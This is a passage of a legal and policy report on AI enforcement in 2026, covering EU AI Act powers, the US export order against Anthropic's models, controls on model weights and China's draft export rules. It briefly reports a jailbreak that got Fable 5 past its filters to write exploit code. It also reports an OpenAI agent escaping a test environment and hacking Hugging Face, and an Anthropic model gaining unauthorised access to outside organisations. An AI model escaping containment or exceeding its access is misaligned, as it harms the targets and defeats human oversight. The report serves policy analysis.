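Early legal commentary has mostly reported the power without examining its legal basis. PPC Land noted in March 2026 that the draft would let the Commission pull a model off the market before a formal finding, but said it created no new substantive obligations. The law firm CMS listed interim measures among the practical implications for providers in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that favours strict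 AI regulation, broadly welcomed the draft and proposed seven changes in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). The question of legal basis will probably remain open until the Commission uses the power and a provider challenges it.

### The provider's rights

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and let it respond. The final regulation gives providers a minimum of 21 days to respond, up from 14 in the draft, and they can ask for more time. A written response can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence.

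After receiving the findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. It gets every document cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest, and they may not share it with the provider. This protects other companies, such as competitors or customers, whose confidential evidence may be in the file. The provider can still find the restriction frustrating, because its own engineers may be best able to spot a technical mistake.

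These rights apply to fines. The 21-day period does not apply to a request under Article 93 or to an interim measure, so the provider would have to rely on the market surveillance rules, which normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

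The Commission generally has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each new investigative step, such as a request for documents, restarts this period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. Time spent in court does not count. The long limit gives the Commission time to build a careful case, but the model might be several generations old by the end.

A provider can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's General Court and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The EU courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. They can annul an order to restrict a model but cannot replace it with their own.

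The order stays in force during a court challenge, keeping the model off the EU market, unless a judge suspends it. The provider must request the suspension and show that the matter is urgent.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could only work with them informally until these powers took effect in August 2026. The European Commission's Q&A page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice. The Commission planned to continue these talks after August 2026 and to use its formal powers when the talks were not sufficient.

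Anthropic's Mythos had already shown the problem with relying on cooperation. The Next Web reported that the EU spent months seeking access to the model, which has strong hacking abilities, before Anthropic agreed in June 2026. The Commission could not yet compel access, and European authorities had to wait while Anthropic used the model and decided who else could use it. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

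Staffing may limit how often the Commission can use its powers. The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

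Outside experts can make up for part of the shortage. The Commission can draw on its Scientific Panel, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. But experts must be independent of AI providers, and the Commission has to consider any contracts they had with a provider in the previous 12 months. These rules may exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, because AI companies often hire them to test new models.

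The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions. The word "simple" could mislead anyone familiar with EU competition law, which lets companies decline to answer simple requests. Under the AI Act, failing to answer can lead to a fine.

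*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers. Some concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. Most recipients had not yet been in informal contact with the AI Office. In September the Commission did not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

By then, incidents over the summer had put both companies under pressure. An OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) had escaped from a test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog.

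On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission what it could do about OpenAI's agents. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that providers needed to get their models under control and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". His statement was a warning and had no legal effect. Cornelißen noted that the Commission had not previously spoken publicly of a possible recall in connection with specific incidents, and judged one unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

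In October the Commission began asking formal questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

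Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By then it had not announced any restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model under the AI Act, or any interim measure or fine.

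If the Commission does open cases, they may take a long time. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, whose main duties for large platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. The team handling them was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition cases.

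Politics could also slow enforcement, since most of the leading providers are American. In July 2026 President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion under a different technology law. A restriction on a leading American model could bring a similar response and would also cut off European companies that have built products on the model. The Commission therefore has reasons to prefer binding commitments, which could make a model safer while leaving it on the market.

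## United States: export control orders against hosted models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order against two Anthropic models under export control law, which restricts what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

### Licences, deemed exports and is-informed letters

The department's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the Act is the main statute for US controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explains that the Act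 gave these regulations a permanent legal basis.

Most exports need no licence. A company needs one if the regulations restrict its product for a particular destination, or if BIS is concerned about who will receive it and what they will do with it. Exporting is then illegal until the company applies for and receives a licence, so the requirement works as a ban that the government can lift for one customer at a time.

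Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. For example, if a company in California gives controlled chip designs to a French engineer on a work visa, this counts as an export to France. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule.

BIS usually changes licence requirements by publishing a rule. It can act much faster by sending an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the chipmaker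 Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025. Before June 2026, BIS had not used one to restrict access to an AI model.

### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Fable 5, the public version, has filters that block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests along with many harmless ones. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026).

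On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) carries Bloomberg's report of the text. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, even those working in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not.

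Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online. The shutdown also cut off customers in allied countries, and President Trump refused British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported the letter. Lutnick kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's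 Mythos*. On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Release to selected security partners |
| 12 June | Off for all users | Off for all users |
| 26 June | Still off | Licence requirement ends for listed organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back online worldwide | Access restored |

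### What the jailbreak could do

The dispute began with a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with cloud services. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its filters, and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety by refusing to fix the problem or pull the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Lutnick's letter justified the order by the risk that foreign military intelligence agencies would use the models,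 and did not mention the jailbreak.

Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws as minor and already known. In a statement on the night of the shutdown, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

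These tests are good evidence that the specific results in Amazon's report were available elsewhere, but weaker evidence of what else the method could have unlocked. Fable 5's filters were the main barrier between the public and the abilities of Mythos 5, so officials had reason to worry that a method that worked on minor flaws might also work on serious ones. Anthropic replied that the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. It also said that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, despite thousands of hours of testing before release.

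The alleged refusal is hard to assess because Anthropic had so little time to respond. According to Reuters' source close to the company, the administration contacted Anthropic on the same Friday it sent the letter. If so, Anthropic had less than a day to examine the report and decide whether to withdraw a new product. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick how long the company had been given to fix the problem.

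Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, and said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, as the body that makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That would weaken the case for the order, but the account comes from the company the order affected.

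### What Anthropic agreed to

The fix was a new filter that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When the filter stops a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments from Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026):

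- to look for security risks and address them proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

In its own announcement, Anthropic promised to give designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with access to their safeguards and staff to help with the tests. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, share its threat reports before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government research. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to discover. Such a scale could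 have helped in June, when the government and Anthropic had no shared standard for deciding whether Amazon's finding justified a shutdown.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The order therefore went from a recall to something close to a conditional release. But the full terms are secret, and Spencer Fane notes that the letter includes no criteria for reimposing controls and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic can't be sure what would count as a breach, and its competitors don't know whether they would have to make the same promises.

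### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence agencies in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

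The first provision covers the danger more clearly than it justifies an order this broad. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence agencies. But the licence requirement covered every foreign person in every country, for any use of the models, which the firm calls unprecedented. Commerce could argue that an order limited to a few countries would have been easy to evade, because a Russian intelligence officer can open an account from almost anywhere. But that argument would apply to almost any online service with a military use, and would leave the provision's list of countries with little purpose.

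Commerce had never used the second provision before, according to an export control expert cited by Reuters. The U.S. Code requires the president to set up a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other departments identify emerging technologies. The four House members asked whether Commerce had consulted other departments and notified the public, as the Act requires, before it controlled these models.

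Kessler testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not require sign-off from State, Defense and Energy. This explains why Commerce chose a letter, but not how it could treat the models as an emerging technology without the joint process described in the Act.

### Weights, outputs or access

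Export law also requires an export, and it is not obvious what leaves the United States when a server in Virginia answers a question from a customer in Paris. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things Commerce could be trying to control: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, or any access to the running model.

Export law fits model weights best, and Rozenshtein calls them the "actual technology item itself". But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees who work with the files. It could even slow a fix by excluding researchers who understand the model. A January 2025 BIS rule put some model weights on the agency's control list, but BIS never enforced the rule and has since rescinded it.

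Some outputs could also count as controlled technology. The Act's definition includes information necessary to develop, produce or use other controlled items, such as some software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote instructions for using such software, sending them to a foreign customer might be an export. An advantage of this theory is that the customer actually receives the technology.

However, Lutnick's letter named the models and did not identify any outputs, or any controlled items that the outputs would help someone make or use. A control on dangerous outputs would also normally leave the rest of the service running. Most chatbot requests have nothing to do with hacking, so under this theory Commerce could justify a complete ban only by showing that Anthropic's filters did not work. Whether they worked is part of the disagreement over the jailbreak.

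The broadest theory, that any use of the model is an export, conflicts with years of BIS guidance. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a foreign customer who uses software on a US server has not received an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology is not a release of it. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

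Commerce's best reply is probably that enough access to a hosted model amounts to a transfer of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can copy some of the model's abilities without obtaining its weights. It can do this by distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this.

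The deemed export rule's treatment of ordinary software does not help Commerce's case. The rule covers source code, which programmers write and people can read, but not object code, the converted form that computers run. It leaves out object code even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that if the possibility of difficult copying is not enough to bring object code under the rule, it should not be enough for access to a model either.

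If remote use is not an export, Anthropic could arguably have kept serving foreign customers without breaking the order. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". But if Anthropic had relied on that reading, it would have risked criminal prosecution over an untested legal question shortly after filing for a stock market listing.

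### A bill and a rule on remote access

A U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would add "remote access" to the 2018 Act alongside exports and transfers. It would cover a foreign person who uses a controlled item over the internet from somewhere other than the item's physical location, if the Commerce Department determines that its use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. A foreign student in Boston using a model on a server in Oregon would fall within the definition. Commerce could then require a licence for such access without showing that any technology had been transferred, but it would still have to show that the model is an item subject to the 2018 Act.

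The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in June, according to *Remote Access Security Act* on the bill tracker PolicySoup. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version a month before the House vote. McCormick's office explained in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access.

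Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked this power in June. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt. The bill's supporters also mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American AI chips through foreign data centres, and said little about chatbots.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed that problem itself in November 2026. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

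The November rule applies to chips and data centres, and does not require a licence for using a hosted model. BIS tied the new requirement to the export or transfer of the physical chips, so it did not have to treat remote use itself as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows the old position on remote access without entirely overturning it.

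By early December 2026, no second letter restricting a hosted model had become public. These letters are confidential, so outsiders might not hear of one unless it disrupted a service. At the July hearing, Kessler warned that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model if its developer ignored the voluntary process in the president's June executive order.

### Limits on court review

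The 2018 Act makes export control decisions hard to challenge. *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of the U.S. Code, exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. The exemption covers the duty to consult the public on new rules and the provisions under which courts normally strike down decisions that are arbitrary or lack evidence.

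A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the powers Congress granted. Legal arguments would therefore have been more useful to Anthropic than technical ones, because a court could have considered whether using a chatbot is an export but might never have decided whether the jailbreak was serious.

Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion did. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to overturn the order, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports. Legion argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The department lifted the controls a week later, so the government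 could argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

HSF Kramer concludes that negotiating may get a company faster results than suing. That is probably true for a developer whose model is losing customers every day. But if developers always settle, the government can keep using the power without a court ever ruling on whether it is lawful.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped a model at home

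Online services often block countries by checking users' internet addresses. This would not have satisfied the June order, because an address shows roughly where someone is but not their nationality. A French engineer in California would have looked the same as an American colleague in the same office. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and it could not have checked their nationalities in 90 minutes.

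If Lutnick had restricted only access from abroad, Anthropic could have blocked foreign IP addresses and kept its American service running, though some users would have evaded the block. A provider that had already verified its users' nationality could have kept serving US citizens and permanent residents while cutting off all other users, wherever they were.

Companies are starting to prepare for this. After the order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks. These checks are easier for a model like Mythos 5, which has a short list of known customers. But each customer might still have to check its own staff, which is why Lutnick's second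 letter also exempted foreign employees of the listed organisations.

Better nationality checks would make export controls less disruptive, but also less useful for stopping a dangerous model. Once a provider can verify which users are American, an order like the one in June would leave the model available to all of them, including any who wanted to use it for a cyberattack. The developer's American employees could also keep using it internally.

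## Export controls on model weights and the protection of published material

A foreign customer who receives a model's weights has a working copy of the model, so export law fits weights better than it fits access to a hosted model. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added weights to its list of controlled items. The Trump administration never enforced the control and removed it in November 2026.

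The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned exports of advanced chips. Its entry for weights, numbered 4E091, covered closed models (those whose weights the developer had not published) trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

### The licence requirement for closed weights

Under the rule, a company needed a licence to send these weights to any other country. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the text, shows that BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in those places could receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely and kept them out of China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

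The security conditions were meant to prevent theft. The weights had to be stored on devices that no other organisation used, and the company had to vet everyone with access to the data centre. Any connection fast enough to copy the weights out within six months had to be limited to narrow functions, such as answering prompts.

The rule also covered some weights that had never been in the United States. If a company in the United Arab Emirates trained a large enough model on chips subject to US controls, it needed a US licence to send the weights to India. But developers from the United States and partner countries could share weights with their permanent foreign employees. The June 2026 order against Anthropic later cut off access for such employees. The rule's guidelines for approved data centres also expressly allowed API access.

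The controls exempted published weights and any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model, so the threshold rose as open models improved. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have needed no licence, even though it exceeded the original threshold. The test did not depend on who had published the open model, so a release by a Chinese company could have removed the controls on an American company's closed weights.

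A company could also retrain an open model and keep the result closed. According to National Law Review, the new weights stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model. If that open model had taken 4 × 10^26 operations to train, the limit on extra training would have been 10^26 operations.

### How the control ended

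Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, but official documents show that the rescission took 22 months.

BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. One version of the release used the wording "announced" a rescission, and another used "initiated". A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the difference in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It found that Commerce had only begun the rescission and that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

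In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a rule for review that would have rescinded parts of the framework, but BIS withdrew the rule in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the framework even though nobody was enforcing it, because the government has five years to bring a case.

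The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that restricted remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the rescission removed 4E091 and most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule.

The control on weights was therefore still law in June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. But Commerce had told its staff not to enforce the control, and Lutnick relied on other provisions.

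Since November, BIS has had no control number specifically for weights. Unpublished weights can still fall under its general rules, which require licences for exports to embargoed countries or listed organisations, and for exports intended for uses such as weapons of mass destruction. BIS can still send is-informed letters.

### One private copy or a public download

The Export Administration Regulations do not apply to most software and technology that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a public website counts as publication. Weights that only approved users can download probably do not count as published, and a licence that forbids users from sharing the weights could also disqualify them.

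Under the Diffusion Rule, this exemption could, oddly, make it easier to publish a model's weights than to send them to one foreign customer. Suppose an American developer wanted to send closed weights above the threshold to a bank in Brazil, to run on the bank's own servers. The developer would have needed a licence, which BIS would normally have refused. If the developer had posted the weights online instead, it would have needed no licence, and anyone could have downloaded them, including the bank and China's armed forces.

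There are practical reasons for exempting published material. A licence requirement cannot keep a file from foreigners who already have it, and scientists need to share their work without asking permission each time. Developers also have little reason to abuse the exemption, since few would give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid a licence application.

The first reason justifies lifting controls after publication, but not leaving developers free to publish in the first place. For open weights, the decision to publish is the one that matters, and in 2025 BIS left it to developers. The guidelines for data centres stated that nothing in them should "prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

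### Whether a letter could forbid publication

No court has decided whether BIS could use an is-informed letter to stop a developer from publishing weights. Weights are unpublished, and so subject to the regulations, until the developer posts them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. Commerce could therefore argue that the upload exports an unpublished item and needs a licence if BIS requires one by letter. This argument avoids the main weakness of the order against Anthropic, because people who download weights do receive the technology.

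The developer could reply that software becomes "published" when someone posts the file publicly, so an exemption that did not protect the upload would protect very little. A letter applies the regulations to one company but cannot change them, so on this view BIS would first have to amend the exemption.

BIS could probably do that quickly, because it does not have to consult the public first. There is also a precedent from the 1990s, when the government kept its controls on encryption software even after the software was published. Two of the people it restricted sued.

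### Bernstein and Junger

In the early 1990s, the State Department classified strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it. Officials told him he needed a licence. Bernstein sued, arguing that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards.

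A federal district court agreed with Bernstein in 1996, as did a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in 1999. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and provided too few safeguards. The full court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent.

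Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department, which by then administered the controls, let him export a printed book chapter containing source code but required a licence for the same kind of code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. Because the rules had since changed, it sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the licence requirement was constitutional.

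Together, the cases support a right to publish source code, but neither court said this right always outweighs national security. The government dropped most of the controls before the Supreme Court could consider them.

### Whether weights count as speech

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, because people cannot read them as they can source code. They compare weights to object code, since both give instructions to a machine and are not a way for people to discuss ideas. They do expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and debate.

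Mark and Scher say that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, which overstates the precedent. Bernstein's program was source code, so the court did not need to rule on object code. The opinion also no longer has legal force.

There are also good arguments that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. Researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and some learn about a model by examining its internal workings. A language model, unlike an encryption program, is also designed to produce language. Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects text that people write with a model, and that listeners have rights as well as speakers. A ban on weights could therefore restrict speech even if the weights are not speech. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although neither is speech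 on its own.

Even if weights receive some protection as speech, a court might still uphold a ban on publishing them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order was directed at what the program did. The government could defend a ban on publishing a model's weights in the same way if it had evidence that the model could, for example, help people build a biological weapon. This defence would be weaker for a ban on every model above a certain size, because many of those models might be harmless.

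Courts also presume that a classic prior restraint, which bans speech before it is published, is unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher think a ban on publishing AI research would face this test. They treat a licensing system for model releases as an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts allow more readily if it has procedural safeguards. Although they doubt that weights are speech, they advise lawmakers to design the system as if a court might disagree.

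The safeguards come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The Supreme Court held that the censor must decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and that a court must rule promptly. An is-informed letter meets these conditions poorly, because it can remain in force indefinitely and the export control law limits what judges may review. Mark and Scher also argue that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for model releases, because courts expect clear authorisation for decisions of such economic and political importance.

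A developer's chance of winning in court therefore depends partly on how the government acts. A letter that suspended one release for 30 days, based on test results a judge could examine, would be much easier to defend than one that imposed an open-ended ban for secret reasons. But a developer that published despite either letter would risk criminal penalties while the courts decided.

### European exemptions for the public domain

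The EU and the UK have similar exemptions. The EU's dual-use regulation, adopted in 2021, exempts most technology and software "in the public domain", which it defines as available without restrictions on further distribution. Copyright restrictions do not remove the exemption, so weights under an ordinary open licence would probably qualify. British rules use nearly the same definition.

The regulation had no entry for model weights when the EU adopted it. Both systems have "catch-all" clauses, which allow authorities to require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the authorities warn, that the recipient may use it for weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes. Such a clause suits a shipment of closed weights to a known customer, but it is much harder to apply to weights posted for public download, because the developer does not know who will download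 them.

### China's draft controls on exporting models

China is moving towards treating publication as an export. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. They include technologies for large models, AI agents and computing clusters. The official announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), set a deadline of 15 November for public comments.

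The draft would ban some exports, including technology for generating malicious code with AI and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Other technologies, such as AI-assisted searches for software flaws, would need a licence. The commerce ministry promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, according to ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). This could work somewhat like the rising threshold in the American rule, but officials would decide when to remove a technology.

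*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports an interview in which a ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua how the draft would apply to models. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would be an export. Offering it to foreigners through an API, app or website would not be, and neither would putting a lightweight version on users' devices. Technology that is already public would be exempt, as Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) confirms. But a developer that wanted to publish new restricted technology would need an automatic licence, which the ministry said it would issue almost as soon as the developer applied.

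| What the developer does | US rule of January 2025 (never enforced) | US rules since 19 November 2026 | China's draft, for restricted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers API access abroad | No licence | Usually no licence | No licence |
| Sends closed weights to a foreign company | Licence, or security conditions for partners | Usually no licence | Licence |
| Publishes new weights | No licence | No licence | Automatic licence |

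With immediate effect, and until the new catalogue is in force, companies must register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad or license them for use there. They must report the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. These requirements fit a sale better than a public download, which has no single recipient.

Companies are nevertheless registering open releases. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

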